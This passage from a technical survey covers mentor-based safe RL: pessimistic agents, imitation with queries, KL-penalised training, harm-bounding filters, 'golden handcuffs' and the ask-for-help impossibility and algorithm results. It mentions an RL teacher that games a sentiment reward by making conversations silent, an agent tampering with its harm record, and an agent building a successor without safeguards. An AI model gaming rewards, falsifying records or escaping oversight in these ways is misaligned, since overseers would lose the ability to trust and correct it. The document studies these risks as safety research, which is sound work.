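4. With the twin in the set, any action that causes the event has a pessimistic value of 0. Either some other action has a positive value and the agent prefers it, or every action has a value of 0 and the mentor decides.

The agent can therefore break the rule only if the probability it assigns to the true world falls to (1 − β)/c, which happens with probability at most (1 − β)/(c × w).

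Suppose w is 0.01 and c is 0.001. For 99% safety, 1 − β must be at most 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one ten-millionth, so β must be at least 0.9999999. With β = 0.9999, the formula's lower bound on the probability of safety is −9, which guarantees nothing.

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which usually raises the probability of the true world. If that probability gets close to 1, a β of 0.99999 is enough. But observation can't raise c, because the twin fits the data exactly as well as the true world does. If the prior halves for every extra bit in a world's program, a c of 0.001 allows about 10 bits for describing the event. For an event that takes 40 bits to describe, the length of five typed characters, 1 − β would have to be about 10⁻¹⁶.

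The same 1% risk covers every event with a c of at least 0.001, because all of these protections fail only when the true world's probability drops too low. The risk therefore does not add up over a long list of dangers.

### Which events the theorem covers

The theorem is much stronger for forbidden actions than for harm that follows an action by chance, because an event must end in an action. Suppose a certain cut kills the patient one time in ten. The death appears in the observation after the cut, so the event "a patient has died" is completed by whatever the robot does next. Before the cut, the twin world lowers the cut's value only by about a tenth, so the robot may go ahead. After the death, every action has a pessimistic value of 0 and the robot calls the surgeon. The theorem requires nothing more. It could rule out the cut itself through the event "a cut with at least a one-in-ten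 chance of killing", but it covers that event only if a program within the limits can compute the chance.

The protection also lapses once the mentor has caused the event. If the surgeon cuts an artery by mistake and rewards continue, the twin is refuted and the robot may cut arteries too. "An artery cut for the second time" is a separate event with its own twin, but it takes more bits to describe, so its c is smaller and the guarantee is weaker.

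A sufficiently pessimistic robot is just as cautious about harmless novelties. It calls the surgeon for the millionth operation even if nothing is unusual about it, because "the millionth operation" is a simple event that any action would complete. It also calls the surgeon for the first use of a better technique.

The agent's caution never lapses if the event is "an action that the mentor has no chance of taking", because the mentor cannot cause it. The probability that the agent ever takes such an action then goes to 0 as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter call this corollary "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". Like Kosoy's safety check, it does not guard against the surgeon's slips.

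### The coin-flip mentor

A more pessimistic agent does not necessarily behave more like its mentor. Cohen and Hutter show this with a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, heads and tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. The agent must eventually do at least as well from every point in time. If it strictly alternated, its discounted value before each tails would be slightly below 0.75, because the next heads comes one step later. It must therefore play heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is. With γ = 0.99, the proof guarantees a share of at least 50.07%.

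This drift is welcome because heads pays more. But suppose an observer is waiting to become 99% certain that the coin is biased. This would probably never happen with the mentor tossing, but it is certain to happen eventually with the agent. The event is easy to compute, so the safety theorem applies to it too, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not take the action that completes it. Together, the two theorems imply that the agent will probably bring the count close to the threshold through steps that are each allowed, and the mentor will then toss the last heads in the ordinary course of tossing. In a hospital, the safety theorem would not rule out harm that built up in this way through the robot's actions and that the surgeon happened to complete.

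### What the agent costs

The true world must be on the agent's list. This is easy to believe if the list contains every world that a program can simulate, but the agent is then infeasible to compute. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that plans to within a chosen error. For an error of 0.01 with γ = 0.99, it goes through every possible history of the next 459 steps. With two actions and two possible responses to each, there are about 10²⁷⁶ histories.

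It is also unclear how much such an agent would outperform a human mentor, which is the reason to prefer it to an agent that simply copies her. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and they expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit them. But the worked example needed 99.99999% pessimism, and far fewer patterns are that certain.

### Copying the mentor and asking when unsure

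An agent that only imitates its mentor doesn't need rewards or world-models. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) constructs such an agent for the same general setting. The imitator has a list of mentor-models that includes the true mentor, and it updates their probabilities whenever the mentor acts. It keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all likelier models. Its probability of taking each action is the lowest that any of these models gives, and it queries the mentor with the remaining probability.

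Suppose the robot has kept two models of the surgeon. One predicts that she cuts with probability 0.7 and waits with probability 0.3, and the other gives each action probability 0.5. The robot takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it cuts 50% of the time, waits 30% of the time and asks her the remaining 20%. As long as the true model of the surgeon is among those kept, the robot never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than she would, which rules out any action she would never take. If w is now the prior probability of the true model, this guarantee holds at all times with probability at least 1 − α/w.

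The number of queries is harder to control. With A actions, the expected sum over all time of the cubed query probabilities is at most

A × (24/w + 12)/α³.

A standard inequality turns this into a bound on the expected number of queries that grows like T^(2/3). For two actions, w = 0.01 and 99% safety, α must be 0.0001, and the sum is at most 4.8 × 10¹⁵. The bound on queries then exceeds the total number of steps unless the run is longer than 4.8 × 10¹⁵ steps, which would take about 150 million years at one step per second.

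In a small simulation, the imitator did much better. It stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. A client quits on finding strong evidence that the choices do not match their tastes. With about half a million possible mentors and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged 487 queries over 32,768 steps, or about 4% of the clients' requests. No client quit in 20 runs.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that are unlikely under the mentor remain unlikely under the imitator. This result is strong for events the mentor would never cause, but it gives almost no information about events that are merely rare. With the numbers above and a run of only 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the mentor is less than about one in 10^7,000,000.

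### When a prediction of the mentor is the only restraint

Developers of language models use a version of the same idea that takes less computation. They train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from the original predictor. The penalty is the KL divergence (the relative entropy from the bandit section) between the trained model's actions and the predictor's. If the penalty were measured against the mentor's own actions, it would be infinite for any action she would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why measuring it against a prediction of her doesn't give the same protection.

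The reason is that a careful Bayesian predictor cannot be sure how the mentor will behave after an event that has never happened before. For every model of her that it considers, there is a twin that behaves identically until the event and then maximises reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the twin has a fair share of the probability, and an agent in training can follow it while adding only a small, fixed amount of divergence. A twin keeps Cohen and Hutter's agent safe because that agent plans for the worst model, whereas this agent can pick the model that suits it best.

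More training data barely helps. As the data grows, more simple events will already have happened, but the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

The accompanying experiment tests part of this argument. The language model Mixtral played a student in a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments), and a second agent, also built on Mixtral, learned to play the teacher. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to an automatic classifier. A hard limit kept its total divergence from plain Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. (Ten nats is roughly the cost of always doing something that the predictor would do once in 22,000 conversations.)

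With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, a safe 0.5. Most of the nats were used in the first few turns, because once a conversation is silent, the predictor also gives silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. Spreading the same total over longer conversations made empty replies no rarer at 10 nats and more common at 20. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred plain Mixtral's transcripts in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teachers and 89% with the 20-nat ones.

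Cohen and colleagues say that the result is bad but not catastrophic. They did seven training runs with a single reward and discarded one in which the agent had learned too little. The silent policy was simple and earned a high reward, but the high reward was not the reason it was simple, so the experiment does not test the claim that reward-maximising policies are usually simple. It does show that a total budget that sounds small can be enough to change behaviour permanently.

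Their remedy is to measure the policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator. As long as the true mentor-model is among those the imitator keeps, its probabilities are never higher than the mentor's, so a policy that stays within a given divergence budget from the imitator also stays within that budget from the mentor. They describe the change as going from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Sometimes no action fits the budget, so the agent has to ask for help. They could not test the remedy because nobody knows a practical way to compute the imitator.

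### Bounding the probability of harm

The same way of choosing models can be used to filter any agent's actions, without a mentor. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) choose models of the world by the imitator's rule, with the same threshold α. Before each action, the filter estimates the probability of harm as the highest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and blocks the action if this estimate exceeds a limit. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the estimate, at any step or for any action.

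They tested this on a bandit with ten arms that explodes if a single reward is too high, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. There were 1,024 equally likely theories at the start, and each episode lasted at most 25 pulls. With α close to 1, the filter rejected few actions and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it rejected nearly everything, and the agent survived but earned little. At intermediate values, the filter performed much like one that averages over all the theories. Because each theory starts with a probability of only 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001.

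The first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is overcaution, which can arise because some simple theory that fits all the data may always predict that a harmless action will cause harm. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, which is how Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids the problem.

They also consider an agent that could tamper with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, no data can distinguish the theory that harm occurs from the theory that harm is recorded. With a small enough α, the filter will very probably keep both theories, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

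### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) supplies the rate that the 2020 theorem lacked, and does so with a simpler agent. The agent maximises expected reward in the ordinary Bayesian way, but its models allow rewards as low as −L, while real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to make it defer.

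The agent also occasionally follows a randomly chosen mentor to learn. At step t, it starts such a run with probability t^(−1/3), and the run lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, that is about 16.7 ln t steps.

| Step | Chance of starting a run | Length of a run | Share of steps the mentor takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1 in 100 | 230 | 70% |
| 10⁹ | 1 in 1,000 | 345 | 26% |
| 10¹² | 1 in 10,000 | 460 | 4% |

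Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor grows roughly like T^(2/3). They also measure regret from the agent's own history.

Their safety theorem covers any event that a short program can recognise. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length of that program in bits and C is a fixed overhead, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has. Unlike the 2020 bound, this guarantee does not depend on the prior probability of the true world, and it holds with certainty rather than with high probability. The protection wears off gradually. If L is 1,000 times larger than necessary, mentors must cause the event 36 times before the agent can.

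However, strengthening the safety guarantee greatly weakens the performance guarantee. With a single mentor, L = 1,000 and a prior probability of 0.01 on the true world, the performance bound becomes informative only after about 10²² steps. This value of L protects only against events with K + C below 10 bits. Extending the protection by one bit doubles the necessary L and multiplies the number of steps by about 64.

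Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that nobody can compute their agent exactly. It also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it will not reach an outcome that needs more skill than any of its mentors has. The guarantee requires that mentors never cause the bad event, even when they take over a situation another policy created, which is the difficulty in the coin-flip example. The agent might also build a successor without handcuffs. Unless L is large enough to cover that event too, a mentor who takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

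## Why a few questions are not enough in general

The agents in the last two sections start with a list of possible worlds or mentors, and their guarantees hold only if the true one is on the list. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues do without a list of worlds. Their robot judges a state by its distance from states in which the surgeon has already answered. They prove that this is not enough in general, but is enough when the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class, which the next section covers.

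### Survival as a product

As in the opening section, the reward at each step, here called the payoff, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps. For example, a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps gives a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

The robot never observes payoffs, so only the mentor's answers are informative. If the robot needlessly takes a risk of one in a thousand, the outcome is good 999 times in 1,000, so it learns almost nothing from its mistakes until one of them is fatal.

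Multiplicative regret is the expected value of

ln(mentor's chance of survival) − ln(robot's chance of survival),

where the mentor's chance is the product of the payoffs her actions would have had in the states the robot met. An earlier section warned that comparing the two on the robot's own path can hide traps. It does not do so here, because the payoff charges the robot for the whole catastrophe at the step that risks it.

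Because the regret is a difference of logarithms, it measures the ratio between the robot's chance of survival and the mentor's. If the regret is 0.01, the robot's chance is about 99% of the mentor's, and if it is 0.69, about half. Earlier drafts of the paper used the plain difference between the two chances, which can be tiny even for a bad robot when the mentor is fallible. A mentor who runs a 0.1% risk at each of 10,000 steps survives about one time in 22,000, so a robot that was certain to fail would have a regret of only 0.00005 under that definition. With logarithms, a robot that runs twice her risk at every step has a regret of 10.

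Vanishing average regret does not rule out catastrophe. Suppose the mentor is perfect and the robot's risk of catastrophe per step is 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Its average regret goes to zero as T grows, but over 10,000 steps it runs a 1% risk each time and survives with probability about 10⁻⁴⁴. Even if total regret settled at 0.69 as T grew, about half of all runs would end in catastrophe. This is why Plaut and colleagues require subconstant regret.

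Plaut and colleagues also consider ordinary additive regret, the sum of the differences between the mentor's payoffs and the robot's. In their later paper, they interpret it as the "total amount of irreversible damage", which suits injuries that are permanent but do not end the run. The impossibility theorem covers both kinds of regret.

### Local generalization

To ask less often, the robot must be able to reuse old answers. The assumption that permits this is local generalization. For some constant L, and for any two states s and s′,

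|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′),

where π is the mentor's policy and μ(s, a) is the payoff of action a in state s. Both payoffs on the left are for the same state s. One is for the action the mentor would take there, and the other is for the action she would take in s′.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which should carry similar risks of cancer if they are alike in density and location. Suppose L is 0.01 per millimetre and the mentor has ordered a biopsy for the 3.1 mm spot. If the robot orders one for the 3 mm spot without asking, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.001 lower than if it had asked.

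If the risk rises abruptly for any spot over 3 mm, the assumption may fail when the state records size as a single number. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. This is fair, but an encoding that moves states further apart also leaves fewer old answers close enough to reuse, so the robot has to ask more.

The assumption concerns the mentor as well as the patients. If the risk of each action changes gradually from state to state and the mentor always takes the safest action, local generalization follows, with a constant at most twice the one that bounds how fast the risk changes. The assumption also requires a fallible mentor to be consistent. If the surgeon makes a dangerous choice for one of two nearly identical patients and the right choice for the other, copying her choice for the first patient to the second is dangerous, and no moderate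 L satisfies the inequality.

### Hiding one bit in each section

In ordinary online learning, the adversary from the opening section, who settles each answer by a coin toss, is enough to make a problem hopeless. Local generalization restricts this adversary, because answers in nearby states can be unrelated only if a wrong answer there does little harm. The proof therefore needs enough coin tosses to use up the robot's questions, and wrong answers must still do enough harm to kill.

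Suppose again that the state is the stiffness of a piece of tissue, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the robot must cut or leave. The readings are drawn independently from the uniform distribution, not chosen by the adversary. Divide the scale into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss has decided which of the two actions is perfectly safe. The surgeon knows the result of every toss and never causes a catastrophe.

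The wrong action is also safe at the edges of a section. Its risk rises towards the middle at the rate L, the steepest that the assumption allows, and peaks at L/(2f), so a wrong guess carries an average risk of L/(4f) over the section. This satisfies local generalization because any reading where the surgeon does the opposite lies in another section, at least as far away as the nearest edge, and the risk is exactly L times the distance to that edge. Since the risk is zero at every edge, each toss can come out either way regardless of the tosses in neighbouring sections.

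The rest of the argument counts mistakes. Let Q be the number of queries.

1. Each query reveals the toss for one section, so at least f − Q sections remain unknown.
2. In an unknown section, nothing the robot has seen depends on the toss, since it observes no payoffs and an answer elsewhere is irrelevant. Whatever its rule, it is wrong half the time on average.
3. If f is much larger than Q, nearly all T readings fall in unknown sections. The robot makes about T/2 mistakes, each with an average risk of L/(4f).
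4. The total risk is therefore about LT/(8f), and the robot survives with probability of about exp(−LT/(8f)).
5. This is an average over all the ways the coins could have fallen, so at least one particular arrangement is as bad. The adversary uses that one.

The result now depends on f. The table uses L = 1, a million steps and 10,000 queries, and accounts for the sections the robot has asked about.

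| Sections | Share the robot can ask about | Average risk of a wrong guess | Total risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | all | 1 in 40,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 1 in 80,000 | 3.1 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1 in 400,000 | 1.1 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 4,000,000 | 0.12 | 88% |

With too few sections, the robot can ask about all of them. With as many sections as steps, mistakes are so cheap that the total risk never exceeds L/8. Plaut and colleagues choose f = √(QT), which lies between the two and equals 100,000 here. If Q grows more slowly than T, this f grows faster than Q, so the share of sections with answers goes to zero. It also grows more slowly than T, so the total risk LT/(8f) grows without limit. (At this horizon 20,000 sections would be harsher, but the theorem only needs regret to be unbounded.)

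The result is that, for every algorithm whose number of queries is sublinear, the worst-case regret is at least a constant times

L × √(T/(Q + 1)),

where Q is the largest number of queries the algorithm makes on average in any environment. The 1 keeps the formula finite for a robot that never asks.

### A perfect mentor and a doomed robot

In the example, the robot asks once in 100 steps and survives about 30% of the time, while the surgeon it is learning from would certainly have survived. With a horizon of 10¹⁰ steps and a million queries, the robot asks 100 times as many questions but has 10,000 times as many decisions to make. The adversary then uses 10⁸ sections, the total risk is about 12.4, and the chance of survival is about four in a million.

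Plaut and colleagues state as a corollary that the worst-case chance of survival for any algorithm with sublinear queries goes to zero as the horizon grows, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe. The printed formula has a supremum over environments, which would be the best case, but the proof bounds the worst one. The corollary needs its own argument because unbounded regret does not by itself make catastrophe likely. An otherwise perfect robot with a one-in-a-million chance of taking an action with payoff 0 would have infinite expected regret but would nearly always survive. In the construction, though, the risk is spread over thousands of small mistakes that the robot makes in almost every run.

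The figures of 30% and four in a million come from the estimate in step 4, which is accurate for this construction because there are so many mistakes that random variation averages out. The formal proof has much weaker constants, so with the same numbers it shows only that the chance of survival is at most about 97% in the shorter run and 46% in the longer one.

A small L postpones the problem. With L = 0.01 the total risk is 100 times smaller, so the robot survives about 99% of the time over a million steps and 88% over 10¹⁰. The risk still grows without limit if the robot asks ever more rarely. The theorem does not apply to a robot that keeps asking at a fixed rate, because T/Q then stays constant. If it asks once every 100 steps, its chance of survival in this construction is about 30% at every horizon, but it never stops needing the surgeon.

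### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives each horizon its own worst-case hospital, rather than describing one hospital in which the robot eventually does badly. These hospitals get more complicated as the horizon grows. The surgeon's policy contains 100,000 independent coin tosses at a horizon of a million steps and 10⁸ at 10¹⁰ steps. To follow the longer policy, she would have to memorise 12.5 megabytes of data.

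The class of policies with f sections has VC dimension f, since they can label one reading from each section in every possible way. The number of sections grows with the horizon, so no class of finite VC dimension covers all horizons. If the number stayed at 100,000, the robot could ask once in each section and have no regret after that. Over 10¹⁰ steps, that is one question per 100,000 decisions. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every conceivable mentor, but does not rule out one for mentors whose policy comes from a class of limited richness.

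The readings were uniformly random, the payoffs never changed and the mentor was perfect, so the robot failed only because her answers in one place gave it no information about her answers elsewhere.

### Without local generalization

A limited policy class is not enough either. Plaut and colleagues also prove a theorem in which the class is very simple but local generalization does not hold. The surgeon cuts if the reading lies inside a particular interval and leaves the tissue alone otherwise. This class has VC dimension 2, because no interval rule can label three readings in increasing order as cut, leave, cut. The readings are again uniformly random. The payoff is now 1 if the robot does what the surgeon would do and 0 otherwise, so a single mistake is certain to be fatal.

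The adversary divides the scale into f sections as before and picks one at random to be the surgeon's interval. With 100,000 sections, a million steps and 10,000 queries:

- The robot can ask in at most a tenth of the sections, so it fails to find the interval at least 90% of the time.
- About 10 readings fall inside the interval over the run, and the chance that none does is about one in 22,000.
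- If the robot has not found the interval and always leaves the tissue alone in sections it has not asked about, the first reading inside the interval is fatal.
- If it instead tries a cut in one of those sections, it has about one chance in 90,000 of having picked the right one.

Its chance of survival is therefore at most about 10%. With 10¹⁰ steps, a million queries and 10⁸ sections, the chance is at most about 1%, and it goes to zero in the limit.

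This problem would be easy if no mistake could be catastrophic. A robot that never cut would be wrong about 10 times in a million, which is excellent by the usual standard of sublinear regret. The finite VC dimension limits how many mistakes a learner has to make, but not how harmful each one is, and here a single mistake can be catastrophic.

Local generalization would limit the loss, but it fails at the edges of the interval, where the risk of cutting jumps from 0 to 1 between arbitrarily close readings. A designer could restore it with an encoding that places the interval far from all other readings, but only by knowing where the interval is. For tissue stiffness, that would mean already knowing when cutting is safe. For X-rays, designers could more plausibly know which features make two images different without knowing which images are dangerous.

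A few questions are enough only under some further assumption, and Plaut and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the only one that could work. They avoided Bayesian inference because of how much computation it requires, but they think it is too early to abandon it as an alternative.

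## Asking only in unfamiliar states: an algorithm that avoids catastrophe

If the mentor's policy comes from a class of limited complexity, an agent can stay almost as safe as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues first proved this in 2025 with an algorithm that used one particular learner. In a later journal paper, they generalized the algorithm to work with other learners.

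In every state, the robot's ordinary online learner predicts what the surgeon would do and proposes that action. A safety rule then determines whether the robot may carry it out or must ask her.

### The rule for asking

The robot keeps a list of the states in which the rule made it ask, with the surgeon's answers. When the learner proposes an action, the robot finds the nearest state on the list in which the surgeon took that action. If that state is within ε of the current one, the robot acts alone. Otherwise it asks, copies the surgeon and adds her answer to the list.

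Suppose again that the state is the stiffness of a piece of tissue, from 0 to 1. The surgeon cuts if the stiffness is 0.5 or above, and ε is 0.05.

| Round | Reading | Proposal | Nearest listed state with that action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | cut | none | asks, surgeon cuts |
| 2 | 0.60 | cut | 0.62 | cuts alone |
| 3 | 0.61 | leave | none | asks, surgeon cuts |
| 4 | 0.47 | leave | none | asks, surgeon leaves |
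| 5 | 0.51 | leave | 0.47 | leaves alone, wrongly |

In round 3 the robot already has an answer from a reading only 0.01 away, but that answer was "cut". Local generalization limits the harm only from actions that the surgeon took nearby, so it doesn't limit the harm from leaving this tissue alone. In round 5 the robot makes a mistake. Because the surgeon left the tissue alone at 0.47, the mistake adds a risk of at most 0.04 × L, where L is the constant in local generalization.

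The robot also asks at random, with the same small probability in every round. These spot checks train the learner.

### A weighted vote among possible surgeons

The learner in both papers is a version of Hedge, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997. It gives every policy in the class a weight and proposes each action with a probability equal to the total weight of the policies that would take it. After a correction, it multiplies the weight of every policy that was wrong by 1/e, about 0.37, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

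Take a class of three threshold rules, which cut from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 upwards. The surgeon follows the middle one.

| | Cuts from 0.3 | Cuts from 0.5 | Cuts from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After a check at 0.6 (surgeon cuts) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| After a check at 0.4 (surgeon leaves) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

At the start, the learner proposes a cut at 0.6 with probability 0.67, which rises to 0.79 after the two checks. A check at 0.9 would change nothing, because all three rules cut there.

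The proof that Hedge makes few mistakes tracks the total weight before rescaling. If policies holding a fraction p of the weight are wrong in some round, the total is multiplied by 1 − 0.63p. The surgeon's own rule is never wrong, so it keeps its initial weight of 1/3, and the total stays at or above that. The sum of all the p's is therefore at most (ln 3)/0.63, or 1.74. Since p is also the probability of a wrong proposal in that round, the learner makes at most 1.74 mistakes on average, however many rounds it plays. With N policies the limit is 1.58 × ln N, which is about 22 mistakes for a million policies.

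Most classes are infinite, so the learner works with a finite list that approximates the class. For threshold rules and a horizon of a million steps, 500,000 thresholds spaced two-millionths apart are enough. The surgeon's threshold is then within one-millionth of a threshold on the list. If the states are smooth with σ = 0.01, the probability that a reading falls between the surgeon's threshold and the nearest one on the list is at most one in 10,000. Because even the best rule on the list is occasionally wrong, Hedge lowers the weights of policies instead of deleting them.

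For a class of VC dimension d, a list of at most (41T)^d policies is enough. If a learner uses this list and sees an answer in every round, its expected number of mistakes grows only like d ln T + 1/σ. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, the robot can use Littlestone's learner instead, and the states need not be smooth.

### Learning from spot checks

A learner that needs an answer in every round would take up the surgeon's time in every round, so the robot trains it only on the rounds with spot checks. This is called label-efficient prediction. Suppose the robot makes k spot checks on average over T rounds, and the learner would make at most R mistakes in k rounds if it got an answer in each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that the robot then makes at most R × T/k wrong proposals over the T rounds.

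The learner commits to its proposal before the robot tosses the coin that decides whether to check it, so a wrong proposal is as likely in an unchecked round as in a checked one. The checked rounds are therefore a fair sample of all rounds. With the three rules above, a million rounds and a check in one round out of 32, the expected number of mistakes is 1.74 in the checked rounds and 32 times that, at most 56, overall.

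The checks have to be random. If the hospital checked only on Mondays, an adversary could save the hard cases for Tuesday. Unfamiliar states are also not a fair sample of all states, so the learner trains on the answers the robot collects there only if a spot check happens to fall in the same round.

The 2025 version of the algorithm took its count of mistakes from Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*. They had in mind a platform that can send only k of its T posts to human reviewers. It learns the right decision for those posts before acting and gets no feedback on the others. When k is larger than about T^(2/3), a version of Hedge that updates only on reviewed posts has regret of order T²/k², and they prove that no algorithm can do better. When the answers arrive only after the decision, the best possible rate is T/√k. With a million posts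 and 100,000 reviews, these rates give regrets of 100 and about 3,160, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The corresponding figure in the journal version is T/k, or 10. It is lower because that version uses the assumption that some policy in the class always agrees with the mentor, whereas Russo and colleagues allow even the best option to be wrong often.

### What a wrong proposal costs

The bound on total risk now takes three steps.

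1. If the proposal matches what the surgeon would do, the robot runs the same risk as she would, whether it asks or not.
2. If the proposal is wrong and the state is unfamiliar, the robot asks and copies her, so again it adds no risk.
3. If the proposal is wrong and the state is familiar, she took the proposed action somewhere within ε, and the added risk is at most L × ε.

The total added risk, or additive regret, is therefore at most L × ε × the expected number of wrong proposals. To bound the multiplicative regret, which compares chances of survival, Plaut and colleagues divide this bound by the lowest payoff any action can have. For example, if the worst action avoids catastrophe half the time, the bound doubles.

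The algorithm needs both the learner and the safety rule. Without the learner, a robot that copied the nearest answer within ε could add a risk of L × ε in every round, for a total of up to 1,000 when L = 1, ε = 0.001 and there are a million rounds. If it had the learner but no safety rule, it might make only 32 wrong proposals in the same run, but any of them could be fatal.

The robot never sees payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever the hospital counts as a catastrophe. The same run therefore satisfies the bound for both nerve damage and fatal bleeding, if local generalization holds for each.

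### Counting the questions

The robot's requests for help are of three kinds. The first is spot checks, of which it makes k on average. The second is requests in unfamiliar states where its proposal is wrong, which cannot outnumber its wrong proposals. The third is requests in unfamiliar states where its proposal is right.

To count this last kind, take two such states in which the surgeon cut. When the robot reached the later one, it was proposing a cut and found no listed cut within ε. The earlier state was already on the list, so the two are more than ε apart. Balls of radius ε/2 around these states therefore don't overlap, and only a limited number fit into the region that the states come from. If states are numbers from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, there can be at most 100 such states per action. If n numbers describe a state, the count grows like (D/ε)^n, where D is the greatest distance between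 any two states the robot meets.

The 2025 paper points out that this argument fails when applied to the whole list. In the example, rounds 1 and 3 put two cuts on the list only 0.01 apart. The robot can ask repeatedly in the same spot if the learner keeps proposing the wrong action there. The proof works because it already has a limit on the number of wrong proposals.

### Choosing ε and the number of checks

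A smaller ε makes each mistake less harmful but leaves more states unfamiliar. More spot checks reduce the number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table gives the results for n = 1 and L = 1, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| Horizon T | ε | Spot checks | Questions in unfamiliar states | Wrong proposals | Total added risk |
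|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.032 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

The number of wrong proposals rises with the horizon, but the loss from each falls faster, so the total loss shrinks. Each row describes a separate robot that uses its own ε from the first operation onward.

The designers must therefore know the horizon. Both papers note that a standard trick removes this requirement, in which the robot sets itself up for some number of steps, then for twice as many, and so on. But the harm done in the early phases remains, so the total can no longer go to zero as the run gets longer, though it stays bounded. With n = 1 and a first phase of 100 million steps, the bounds for all the phases add up to about 0.063, even if the robot runs forever.

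The theorem also allows better settings than the published ones. Setting ε = T^(−2/(2n+1)) and k = T^(2n/(2n+1)) makes the number of spot checks equal to the number of balls. For n = 1 and a million steps, this gives about 20,000 questions and a total added risk of 0.01. The journal version's settings give about 33,000 questions and a risk of 0.032, and the 2025 version's settings give about 110,000 questions and a risk of 0.01.

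With the journal version's settings, nearly all the questions are spot checks, and many teach the learner nothing, like the check at 0.9 in the example. A learner could instead ask more often when its policies disagree. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) studies a forecaster that chooses which answers to collect. In simulations over 50,000 rounds, it collected far fewer answers than a forecaster that collected all of them, and its regret was only slightly higher. The proof for the surgical robot does not cover such a learner, because the proof relies on every round having the same chance of a check.

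### How long the horizon must be

With the published settings, and again with constants set to 1, the share of steps on which the robot asks and the bound on its total added risk are both T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe a state. Both fall below one tenth once T exceeds 10^(2n+2).

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Horizon needed | Time at one decision per second |
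|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 3 hours |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 12 days |
| 3 | 10⁸ | 3 years |
| 10 | 10²² | 3 × 10¹⁴ years |

The last figure is more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. Even with the better settings described above, the horizon for n = 10 is 10²¹ steps. With ten dimensions, the robot needs an enormous number of answers before most states have a neighbour on the list. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving it an initial set of recorded decisions, which a hospital already has, so that it would not need to cover the whole space by asking.

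Setting the constants to 1 understates the regret bound. For threshold rules with σ = 0.01 and L = 1, the constants in the proof allow about 810 wrong proposals over a million steps instead of 32. The bound on the total added risk is then 0.81, which guarantees little, and it falls below 0.1 only after about 18 billion steps. If L is 0.01, a few hundred steps are enough. The robot can run the algorithm without knowing L, but the hospital can't tell how many steps the bound needs to fall below 0.1 without it.

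The bound is also consistent with the impossibility theorem. In the theorem's million-step example, d = 100,000, so the bound on wrong proposals is above three million and rules out nothing, because it exceeds the number of steps.

### When an adversary picks exact states

Smooth states are not always necessary. For threshold rules, on which the halving adversary defeats every ordinary learner, Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm that handles this adversary. It works when a single number describes the state and the surgeon's policy switches between actions only a limited number of times.

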